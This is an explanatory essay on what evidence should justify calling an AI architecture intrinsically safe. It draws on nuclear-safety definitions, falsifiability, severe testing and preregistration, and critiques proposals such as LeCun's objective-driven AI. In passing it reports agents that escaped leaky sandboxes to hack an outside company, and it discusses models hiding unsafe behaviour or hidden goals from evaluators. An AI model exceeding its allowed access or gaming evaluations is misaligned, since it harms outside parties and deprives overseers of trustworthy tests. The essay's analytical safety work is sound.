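# What evidence should be required before an AI architecture is credited with intrinsic safety

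## What does it mean to call an AI architecture intrinsically safe?

An AI architecture is the fixed design of an AI system: its components, what they compute, how they connect and what signal the system learns from in training. Some researchers argue that the right architecture would make a system safe whatever people later train it or ask it to do. They call such a system "safe by design", "inherently safe" or "intrinsically safe". They mean that a system of that design cannot, or almost cannot, cause a certain kind of harm, and that an engineer could point to the reason in the plans, not just to the system's good behavior so far.

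In most current safety work, developers train a general-purpose model, train it further to behave well (fine-tuning), and then surround it with filters and monitors. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun asked instead for machines that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a new nonprofit directed by cryptographers and AI researchers, gives a reason for wanting this. Its founders argue that testing is good at finding failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". This limit also makes their own goal hard to check, because an outsider needs some reason other than test results to believe a designer who says a hazard is absent.

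### Design, training and added protection

People often say "the AI" without specifying whether they mean the architecture, the trained model, the added safeguards or the deployed system. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the architecture leaves open, so two systems with the same architecture can have different weights and behave quite differently. Added safeguards are whatever a developer puts around the trained model, such as a filter that checks its answers before a user sees them. The deployed system is all of these plus the tools, users and surroundings it works among.

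An example in *AI Safety* (2026) shows why the difference matters. An agentic scaffold, meaning code that lets a model take actions, proposes to install a software patch. Before the patch goes in, a deployment layer compares a separate model's forecast of the consequences with a safety threshold. The forecasting model might well be safe by design, but whether the patch does harm also depends on the threshold and on whoever chose it.

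A village beside a river shows how safety can enter at each of these points. If the founders build on high ground, the water does not reach the houses, which is intrinsic safety. If they build on the flood plain behind dikes, the safety is added. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* uses these two cases to explain the idea. A third village could have no dikes and rely on residents who have practised leaving when the river rises. This is trained-in safety, and its AI counterpart is a chatbot that has learned from human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. Dikes can breach, and residents can sleep through sirens. High ground also has limits, since it protects only against floods below a certain height and does not protect against fire.

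Authors do not always keep these apart. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) lists value alignment and defence against adversarial inputs as ways to achieve "inherent safety", alongside designs whose structure forces outputs to obey set constraints. Value alignment usually means training a model to have good aims, and later training can undo the result because it is stored in the weights. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make a more useful distinction between methods that adjust a neural network's weights or internal activity and "safety by design", which mostly means giving up neural networks or departing from the standard recipe for training them. However, the kind of training signal a system receives is part of its architecture as defined above, so a rule such as "never reward the model for the effects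 of its answers" is a design choice, while whatever the model learns under that rule is trained-in.

### The nuclear engineers' definition

Reactor designers had this argument decades ago. By the late 1980s they were describing new plants as "inherently" or "passively" safe, usually without defining the terms and sometimes with definitions that contradicted one another. In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought specialists together in Västerås, Sweden, to agree on terms. Their work became the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (TECDOC-626, 1991).

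The agency treats "intrinsic" and "inherent" as synonyms. It defines an inherent safety characteristic as safety achieved through "the elimination of a specified hazard" by the choice of material and design concept. It gives the example of a plant with no combustible materials, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else happens during an accident. This safety doesn't depend on a pump starting or an operator noticing a problem.

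The IAEA equates inherent safety with absolute safety against the hazard in question, not with a low probability of harm. A design that keeps a hazard and controls it has engineered safety rather than inherent safety, however rarely the controls fail. This is true even of passive systems, which rely on things like gravity or natural convection and need no outside power, because structures can still break and people can still interfere with them. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of fire insulation, which nobody has to switch on, but which can fall off or be taken down by an inspector who forgets to put it back.

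A whole nuclear plant would deserve the label only if designers eliminated every one of its hazards, including radioactive fission products that go on giving off heat, a reserve of reactivity that could drive a surge in power, high temperatures, high pressures and energetic chemical reactions. The agency judged that impossible at practical sizes, so it advised against calling any plant or reactor "inherently safe" without qualification. Chemical engineers reached the same view about their own plants. AIChE's *Inherently Safer Design* (2012) restricts even the comparative "inherently safer" to specific hazards and warns that a change which reduces one hazard will shift others and may create new ones.

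The IAEA's drafters also set a "sanity test" for their definitions. No definition may allow Three Mile Island, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, or Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986, to count as inherently safe on the information available before the accidents. The timing matters because the danger is obvious after a disaster. Before the accidents, both plants would have met a definition based on a clean record and the designers' confidence.

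Most of this carries over to AI, with two adjustments. The IAEA wanted anyone who understood a component to be able to tell quickly, without calculation, whether it met the description. That is feasible for combustible materials but much harder for a hazard such as deception, which is a pattern of behaviour and not a part that an engineer could remove. Even the most developed AI proposals offer only a low probability of harm under stated assumptions, which the IAEA's wording would exclude. It seems reasonable to relax that wording if the claimant states the probability and the assumptions, because the strict version would apply to almost nothing of interest. The second adjustment is to allow for the fact that AI systems, unlike concrete, become more capable from one year to the next, so a design that contains a weak system may not contain a strong one.

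### A five-part form for the claim

With those adjustments, a claim that an AI architecture is intrinsically safe should fit in one sentence: *systems of design A avoid hazard H within envelope E because of mechanism M, up to capability level C.* The envelope is the range of uses, inputs and surroundings that the claim covers. A program with no network access is a simple test case.

| Part | What it must state | A program with no network access |
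|---|---|---|
| Design (A) | What stays fixed | The program and its machine, which has no network socket and no radio |
| Hazard (H) | Which harm | The program attacks another computer, or sends it data, over a network |
| Envelope (E) | Which uses and surroundings | A locked room where operators read answers on a screen, attach no devices and copy no files |
| Mechanism (M) | Why the harm does not occur | No signal has a path from the machine to a network |
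| Capability (C) | How able the system may be | Too weak to open a path, for instance by persuading an operator to carry a file out |

The completed claim is believable but narrow. It doesn't cover bad advice, wrong calculations, damage to files on the machine itself, or anything harmful that an operator reads on the screen and carries out by hand. It also applies only to the program running on that machine. If someone copies the program to a laptop with a wireless card, the claim no longer holds, even though the weights are unchanged.

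Isolation in practice has often been weaker than this. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's account of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked an outside company, Hugging Face. The agents should have been in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), but LeCun says these were "leaky and horribly designed". He is calm about the incident because he thinks better engineering would have prevented it. The incident also illustrates the difference between added and intrinsic safety, because the sandbox was a barrier that held only as long as its builders had made no mistakes. A definition that would have let OpenAI describe those agents in June, before the incident, as systems without network access would fail the IAEA's sanity test.

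The form also separates a claim about an architecture from a claim about one trained model. Let W be all the sets of weights that training could produce under design A. The architectural claim covers every member of W with capability at most C, or all but a stated small fraction of those members, in every situation inside E. A developer who tests one chatbot is testing only one member of W.

Published claims often leave some of the five places empty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents within approved enterprise environments. This claim specifies an envelope but no hazard or mechanism, and the paper rightly treats such a statement as a placeholder for more specific claims beneath it.

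*ARYA* (2026), which presents an architecture of the same name, makes a bolder claim. Its governing principle, "You Can't Fire the Safety Guy", is that no component of the system can disable, bypass or remove its Safety Kernel. The paper specifies both a design and a mechanism: the core safety logic sits in modules that the system cannot modify, and an automated prover called Z3 checks safety properties. But the principle does not specify what harm the kernel would prevent. It covers interference by the system's own components but not by an intruder with access to the servers, and it sets no capability level. As evidence, the paper cites a perfect score on an AI Safety Index, but that score reflects only the items on the index and cannot establish that no component could ever get round the kernel.

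Four proposals account for much of the serious discussion:

- **Scientist AI** comes from Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, his nonprofit in Montréal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so that it should not acquire goals of its own.
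- **Guaranteed safe AI** would pair a system with a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a checkable proof that the system's actions avoid them.
- **Assistance games**, an approach that Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has championed, give a machine the aim of satisfying human preferences that it does not know for certain. The uncertainty is meant to give it an incentive to ask questions and accept correction.
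- **Objective-driven AI** is LeCun's proposal. The system plans by searching for the actions with the lowest cost, and permanent "guardrail" terms raise the cost of dangerous ones. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that this would make systems safe by construction, and AMI Labs, the company he co-founded, promises planning "subject to safety guardrails".

### What safety credit buys

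Safety credit is permission to rely on a design feature, and its most direct use is to justify dropping some other protection. For example, a laboratory that believes its model cannot form goals of its own may see little point in paying for monitoring for signs of such goals.

Crediting an architecture with intrinsic safety can also bring lighter scrutiny. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already allows this kind of relief, although it is based on a model's resemblance to other models rather than on its architecture. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories do not have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that a developer can skip independent external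 evaluation by showing that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies.

Funding is another way to credit an architecture. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero to develop what LawZero calls a fundamentally new form of AI. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the organisation will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada. Mistakenly funding research does less harm than other kinds of mistaken credit. If the idea fails, the two governments lose money, but everyone learns something. Removing a safeguard because of the same idea carries a different kind of risk.

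Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion. If all ten share the same weakness, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, so that all three fail together one time in a thousand. The developer adopts a new architecture, credits it with failing only one time in a thousand, and removes two of the safeguards. The calculated failure rate drops to one in ten thousand. If the architecture in fact does nothing, the true rate is one in ten, a hundred times worse than with the original three safeguards.

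An error of this kind also affects every system built to the design, because they all receive the same credit and share any flaw in the mechanism. Chemical engineers have far more experience with inherently safer design, and they still combine it with other protections. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) calls it the most robust way of dealing with risk but expects most facilities to have passive, active and procedural protections too. Withholding credit also has a drawback, because a developer who gains nothing from a safer architecture has little reason to build one.

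### Whether safety can belong to a model at all

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use the model.

Their best example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page. A language model can write a persuasive one, but "phishing emails are just regular emails", with a deadline and a link to click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They make a similar case about biological weapons, where most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are ordinary questions about biology. Improving the model's values or intelligence would not help, because the information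 it needs is outside the model.

This argument is very strong for misuse, and anyone who claims that an architecture is safe against misuse in general should have to answer it. The five-part form shows where such a claim fails. If the hazard is "helps a fraudster" and the envelope is open public use, the mechanism part stays blank, because no feature of the design can respond to information the system never receives.

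Other hazards depend on facts that the design does control. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write mainly about misuse, say that their own argument applies less strongly to accidents and several other failures. They also accept exceptions such as sexual images of children, where the content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, similarly write that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, while people who work on the most advanced models also ask questions that reach beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

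A claim that names its hazard and its envelope therefore survives the objection, because it supplies the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. Bengio and colleagues argue roughly that their predictor is unlikely to become dangerous through hidden goals of its own, and they expressly exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. The objection still limits how much credit even a claim this careful can earn, because protection against misuse has to come mostly from outside the model. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and blocklists of malicious addresses, which people would need just as much if every language model's architecture prevented it from forming goals.

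## When can such a claim be tested?

A safety claim can specify its design, hazard, envelope, mechanism and capability level and still be untestable if its defenders are free to explain away every failure. Philosophers of science have argued about this freedom for about a century, in a dispute called the demarcation problem, which began as an attempt to distinguish science from practices that only resemble it, such as astrology. They have never agreed on how to make that distinction, but they have learned a good deal about how people protect a favourite theory from evidence, and people can protect a safety claim in the same ways.

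### Popper and his critics

Karl Popper traced his interest in the problem to 1919, when Arthur Eddington photographed stars during a total eclipse to check Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend their light by a small, precise amount. The photographs agreed with the prediction, but they could easily have contradicted it. Popper compared this with a conversation he had that year with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper described a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler, who had not seen the child, explained the case at once, citing his "thousandfold experience". Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, retells both stories and thinks Popper was right to see a difference, whatever the faults of the rule he drew from it.

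Popper held that a statement is scientific only if it could conflict with some conceivable observation, a property he called falsifiability. He gave little weight to a theory's successes unless they came from tests that could have refuted it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, applies part of this idea by asking developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. A developer who reports that a model is below a danger threshold because it did badly on easy tests must also state which scores would have put the model above that threshold.

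The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already seen why falsification is hard in practice. A theory T almost never yields a prediction O by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, for instance that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering:

(T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If O is false, it follows only that at least one item in the brackets is false. Logic alone does not determine which one, so a defender of T can blame any of the others. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they searched for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

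The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended Duhem's point to all human knowledge, including the laws of logic, so people often speak of a single Duhem–Quine thesis. Pigliucci keeps the two apart, and Duhem's narrower version is the useful one for safety claims, because a robot's defenders can easily blame its sensors but won't give up the laws of logic.

*The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (Laudan, 1983) argued that no single criterion separates science from non-science. Under falsifiability, the status of statements that something exists, such as "there are atoms", is unclear. Flat-Earthers' claims would count as scientific because they can be tested, even though they have failed. Being well tested is no better as a criterion, because much of science is speculative and much well-tested knowledge, such as that in carpentry, is not science. Laudan proposed asking whether a belief is well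 founded instead of whether it is scientific. Testability, he wrote, "entails nothing whatever about belief-worthiness". A developer's refutable safety claim is therefore worth testing, but its refutability alone is no reason to credit the architecture with safety.

Later philosophers kept the distinction between science and pseudoscience but gave up looking for a single criterion. Pigliucci treats "science" as a word like "game", covering activities that resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. He places fields on two scales, empirical support and theoretical soundness. String theory scores high on theory and low on evidence, and many arguments for safe AI architectures probably belong near it. Sven Ove Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008, revised 2025) lists seven warning signs, including handpicked examples, unwillingness to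 test a testable theory, disregard of refuting results, and tests arranged so that they can only confirm the theory.

Such lists can become too long, and Hansson mentions a compilation of 70 criteria. He also describes a simpler approach from Maarten Boudry, who would look for the ways an unreliable theory is made to look reliable, because these are far fewer than the countless ways a theory can be unreliable. This approach suits safety credit well, because a regulator needs to know whether the evidence is as good as it looks and doesn't have to decide whether a line of AI research is a science.

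### One counterexample or none

Take a design for hospital delivery robots whose maker claims that every robot of this design avoids knocking people over in corridors. If W is now the set of robots that the design can produce, and E is the envelope as before, the claim is:

for every robot x in W and every situation s in E, x knocks nobody over in s.

One robot that knocks over one visitor refutes this universal claim. No number of uneventful deliveries proves it.

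Now suppose the maker claims only that some safe version of the design exists:

there is a robot x in W such that, for every situation s in E, x knocks nobody over in s.

No number of collisions by different robots can refute this existence claim, because the next robot might be the safe one. Good results cannot establish it either. Producing a black swan proves that black swans exist, but proving that a robot is safe would require knowing how it behaves in situations it has not yet met. Settling the existence claim would take an argument about the design itself, such as a proof that a safe version is possible or impossible.

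Existence claims are still worth making. Much research starts from one, and they can justify a grant. But a hospital buys particular robots, and the possibility that a safe robot could exist somewhere in W does not justify removing their bumpers.

Many realistic claims allow a few exceptions, and they can be tested only if the claimant says how many. Suppose the maker says that at most one robot in a thousand will ever knock anyone over. If inspectors pick ten at random and one of them knocks someone over, this does not strictly refute the claim, but a result at least that bad had only about a 1% chance if the claim was true (1 − 0.999¹⁰). If the maker says only that "almost all" of the robots will never knock anyone over, inspectors cannot calculate that chance, so the same collision does not count against the claim.

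A universal claim can turn into an existence claim through a series of reasonable qualifications. After the first collision, the maker finds a badly fitted sensor and says that every *properly calibrated* robot is safe. A calibrated robot then hits a patient in a wheelchair, and the maker says that the claim holds for every calibrated robot *with a good enough model of how people move*. If "good enough" just means good enough to avoid collisions, the claim is now true by definition and no collision can refute it. Its only remaining factual content is that such a robot could be built, yet the maker may still advertise the design as safe.

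Philosophers call switching between the two versions a motte-and-bailey, after a type of castle. Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman borrow the comparison from Nicholas Shackel in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*. The bailey is open land that its owner wants but can barely defend, and the motte is the stone tower he retreats to under attack. Here the bailey is "this design is safe" and the motte is "a safe version is possible". Boudry and Braeckman add that someone skilled at this may accuse critics of misrepresenting him, which is easy when he holds two positions.

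### Four ways to explain a failure away

Popper wrote that people can "immunize" any theory against criticism, and that scientists must therefore rule out at least some of these rescues (quoted in lecture slides by Ondráček, 2021). He was right not to rule out all of them. Astronomers found Neptune because they explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet instead of rejecting Newton's theory. Four rescues are especially convenient for defending safety claims, and each is sometimes the correct explanation.

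The maker may say that the failed robot did not truly follow the design. For example, it may have chosen its route with a third-party language model, while the design calls for a planner. The reply is fair if the published definition already excluded such robots and an outsider could have seen before the collision that this one did not qualify. It also helps to check whether the maker had been counting that robot's uneventful deliveries as successes for the design.

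When a design fails, an engineer's most natural reply is probably to blame the implementation. Yann LeCun did this when he blamed leaky sandboxes for the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and, as Forlini reports, called such incidents "totally preventable". He was discussing another company's agents, not his own design, but any architect could make the same argument. The reply is legitimate if investigators can find evidence of the fault besides the failure itself, as astronomers could look for Neptune with a telescope, and if repairing the fault stops the failure. The reply is weaker if every builder makes some mistake. A design that is safe only when built perfectly is of little use to a hospital, so the claim must include the condition "built without serious error", along with evidence that real builders meet it.

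A third reply is that the harm was out of scope. A robot that never knocks anyone over may still deliver the wrong drug, and the maker can fairly answer that the claim was about collisions, provided it said so beforehand. Bengio and colleagues excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse in advance from their claim about Scientist AI. The reply is unfair if the maker narrows the scope after the event, for example by answering that pinning is not knocking over after a robot pins a patient against a wall. Even when an exclusion is fair, users need some other protection against whatever it leaves out.

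The maker may also say that the benefit will appear only at greater capability. The robot hits people, the maker says, because it is still bad at predicting where they will walk, and the collisions will stop when it gets better. That might be true, since some safety mechanisms need a competent system to run them. But the maker has to say how competent the system must be, on what measure, and what observers should see along the way, for instance that collisions fall by half whenever prediction error does. Otherwise nobody can tell when the benefit is overdue. Waiting is also risky, because a more capable system will usually do more damage if the promise turns out to be false.

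In all four cases the reply is much more credible if the maker wrote down the relevant definition, condition, scope or threshold before the failure, which is the reason for preregistration. A single excuse made afterwards does not prove bad faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a biochemist who misreads one experiment, which is ordinary bad science, with another who runs a series of sloppy experiments and always reads them as support for the same unorthodox view. Imre Lakatos, who assessed whole series of theories, would also have asked whether each revision predicted anything new that turned out to be true.

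### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose the claim is refutable, nobody has moved its boundaries, and the robot passes its test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, which holds that a claim becomes more credible when it passes a test that would very probably have found a flaw if there was one.

The odds that a system is safe after it passes a test are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the share of safe systems that pass to the share of unsafe systems that pass. The table shows how large the difference can be between two tests of a system that started with a 10% chance of being safe, which is odds of one to nine.

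| | Weak test | Severe test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 90% | 5% |
| Effect of a pass on the odds of safety | × 1.06 | × 19 |
| Chance that the system is safe after a pass | 10.5% | 68% |
| Chance that the system is safe after a failure | 5.3% | 0.6% |

Safe systems do equally well on both tests, so the strength of a pass as evidence depends on what share of unsafe systems the test catches. A company that reports only that its own system passed has left that number out. The weak test would catch one unsafe system in ten, so passing it hardly changes how likely a system is to be safe.

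Repeating the weak test is a poor remedy. Even if the repeats were independent, it would take 55 passes in a row to match one pass of the severe test, and a safe system would do that only about 6% of the time. Repeats are seldom independent, since a test that never puts a wheelchair in the corridor will miss the same fault on every run.

Neither Popper nor Mayo would have put it quite this way. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) points out that Popper's degree of corroboration is explicitly not a probability that a theory is true. The percentages in the bottom two rows depend on a starting figure that somebody has to choose, though the factors of 1.06 and 19 do not. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) adds that Mayo's notion of severity also depends on which specific error a test probes, which a single number leaves out. A test that catches nearly every robot with bad brakes may be useless for finding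 robots that misjudge wheelchairs.

The pass rate of unsafe systems is the hardest number to get, because someone has to have unsafe systems and test them. This is harder for AI than for bridges or brakes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants researchers to treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. If unsafe systems recognise the test and pass it 99% of the time, while safe ones pass 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by about 0.96, which makes it very slight evidence of danger.

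Navaie also examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, and Navaie estimates that up to 28% of such papers might have an independent check, but even that rate would make the practice uncommon.

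### When nobody can observe the thing predicted

Some AI hazards are harder to see than a collision. If an architect claims that a design never produces hidden goals, testers have to infer whether it has produced any from other evidence, usually behaviour. Consciousness researchers have the same problem, because they cannot observe another creature's experience directly. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) gives a formal analysis of the consequences.

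In their set-up, an experimenter records a dataset o from some physical system, such as a brain. The theory predicts a set of possible experiences, pred(o), from part of the data, typically what goes on inside the system. The experimenter infers one experience, inf(o), from another part, typically what a person reports. If the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, the theory is false.

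At least in principle, we can replace the system with another that gives exactly the same reports but works differently inside. A computer could imitate a brain's responses, and a single-layer neural network can stand in for a deep one, since both kinds can approximate any given function. Because the reports are the same, inf(o) stays the same, but the internal data differ, so for a suitable substitute pred(o) changes. If the two predictions have nothing in common, the inferred experience cannot match both, and the theory is wrong about at least one of the systems. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if prediction and inference are independent, every theory with even minimal content is already false.

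Tying prediction and inference together is the obvious solution, but it makes the theory unfalsifiable. If being conscious of something simply is being able to report it, for instance, then prediction and inference rest on the same data and can never disagree. Kleiner and Hoel think falsification is still possible, but that the field has to change how it tests theories.

A claim about hidden goals can fail in either way. Suppose an architect says that design A never produces hidden goals and design B often does, and testers judge by behaviour alone. If somebody builds a B system that behaves exactly like an A system, the testers must give both the same verdict, and the architect's distinction fails for one of them. If the architect responds by defining "hidden goals" as whatever B systems have, no test can count against the claim.

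AI researchers can get around this problem more easily than consciousness researchers can. Where possible, they can define the hazard as an observable event, such as an injury or a network attack, which testers can detect without a theory of what happens inside the machine. For hidden goals, they can deliberately train a goal into a model and see whether an inspection method finds it. This gives them a known answer to check against, which nobody has for another person's experience. The example of the two neural networks is also a warning for architects. If a design can approximate any function, some settings of its weights will make it behave badly, so a safety claim for it has to explain why training would not reach those settings or why another part of the design would block the result.

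### LeCun's claim for objective-driven AI

LeCun's wording has varied. At MIT in July 2023, he presented objective-driven AI as a route to systems that learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". The following March, on his Harvard slides, LeCun (2024) listed "controllable & safe" under "Desiderata", as an aim rather than a finding, and added the phrase about design and fine-tuning. He repeated that phrase in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he said that large language models are the systems made safe by fine-tuning. *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* quotes a press release in which his company, AMI Labs, promises systems that "are controllable and safe", with no mention of design. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks that recent incidents with AI agents had exposed,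 according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

"Safe by design" sounds like a universal claim, while "engineering can control the risk" is closer to an existence claim. A comparison by LeCun, reported by Digital Watch, falls somewhere between the two. He likened the risk from future AI to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. That standard is attractive, but it is one of engineered rather than intrinsic safety, because aircraft can still fall.

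The mechanism itself is clear enough to test. An objective-driven system predicts the result of each possible action with a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings, and the cost it minimises is, in simplified form:

total cost = task cost + λ × guardrail cost,

where λ is the weight given to safety and both costs depend on the *predicted* result.

Suppose a hospital robot built this way can take a crowded corridor at a task cost of 40 or a quiet one at a task cost of 70. The world model predicts a collision in the crowded corridor, which adds a guardrail cost of 100. With λ at 1, the crowded route has a total cost of 140, so the robot takes the quiet one. But if the world model fails to predict the collision, the crowded route has a total cost of only 40 and the robot takes it, even though the guardrail works as designed. The robot also takes the crowded route if λ is set to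 0.2, because the total is then 60. And if the guardrail term counts only collisions with standing adults, it adds nothing for a collision with a child on the floor.

Each of these failures gives a defender an auxiliary assumption to blame, and LeCun's original proposal leaves several of them open. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* observes that a component called the configurator adjusts the costs, and that the proposal does not specify what the guardrail terms are or how the configurator learns to adjust them. The strongest testable version of the claim would have to close these gaps. For the hospital robot it might read:

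*Every robot that chooses its movements only by minimising a cost, with guardrail terms and weights that neither training nor users can change, will injure people in hospital corridors at most once in 100,000 hours, whatever delivery task people give it or retrain it for, because the search rejects any movement that the world model predicts will injure someone. This holds for robots that plan no more than a minute ahead and cannot alter their own software, and whose world models have passed a stated accuracy test run by outsiders.*

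The figures are only illustrations, but a claim of this kind can fail a test. "Not by fine-tuning" also implies the risky prediction that injuries should stay under the limit even if someone retrains the robot to hurry. The same retraining might well erode caution that came only from training. Whoever counts the injuries has to use hospital records or separate cameras. Relying on the robot's own guardrail cost would fall into the second of Kleiner and Hoel's traps, because the robot chooses its movements to keep that number low.

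The evidence so far is mainly about the world model. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that in early June AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion but had a team of roughly a dozen and no product. The article describes two preprints that LeCun's research circle posted in late May. One proves a mathematical result about JEPA, the architecture LeCun favours for world models, which predicts abstract summaries of what will happen rather than every pixel. The other finds that current world models are brittle. Neither, as Tech Times describes them, tests whether guardrails prevent harm, but brittleness matters because a guardrail cannot stop a collision that the world model fails to predict. The article also says that the architecture's guarantees depend heavily on how people train it. Those guarantees concern what the model learns, not safety, but if the guardrails depend on the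 model, some of the safety comes from training rather than from the architecture.

The OpenAI incident is little evidence either way about LeCun's design, since those agents were not built to it. But Forlini quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". LeCun also proposes to build a machine that efficiently pursues the objective it is given, so his guardrails would have to stop harm in this kind of case. Researchers could start testing those guardrails on small robots or in simulation, without waiting for human-level AI. For now, the case for objective-driven AI is good enough to justify funding the research, but not to justify a hospital taking the bumpers off.

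## What should be settled before the test is run?

A robot maker who writes down what counts as a collision before a trial cannot quietly redefine the word afterwards. Psychologists have formalized this practice as preregistration, and medical researchers have used a version of it for longer. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts why psychologists adopted it. In 2015 a large collaboration published its attempts to repeat earlier psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce), but only 36% of the repeats did. Attention shifted from fraud to the many small choices that honest researchers make after seeing their data.

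### How registration works

The researchers write a plan that states their hypothesis, which results would count against it, what they will measure, how much data they will collect and how they will analyse it. Before collecting any data, they deposit the plan in a public registry that records the date. They report every planned analysis in the finished paper. They may add others but must label them as exploratory, meaning that the results suggest a hypothesis to test later.

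Suppose a bumper sensor does nothing, and its makers compare robots with and without it on 20 measures, such as collisions, near misses and hard braking. If the measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). Makers who choose their measure after seeing the data can therefore usually find a benefit to report. If they announced collisions as the main measure and then report near misses instead, they have switched outcomes. If they also write as though they had expected an effect on near misses all along, a lucky result looks like a successful prediction. Readers can detect both practices by comparing the paper with a plan published before the test.

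A plan does less about unpublished studies, because researchers can still withhold a disappointing result. Registered reports, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013 and more than 300 journals now accept, address this by having journals decide whether to publish before the results are known. The guide *Practical routes to preregistration* describes a two-stage process. Researchers first submit the question, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers judge them before any data exist. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. They can later make only minor changes to the plan, which an editor must approve.

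### Does it change what researchers find?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8%) showed such a benefit.

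In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If the investigators had been free to pick their main outcome at the end, almost half of them might have reported a success, which is not far from the old rate.

The study cannot show that registration caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it does. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found some rival explanations unlikely. For example, the share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo was about the same before 2000 (60%) and after (64%). But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new drug had less room to improve outcomes, and the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials.

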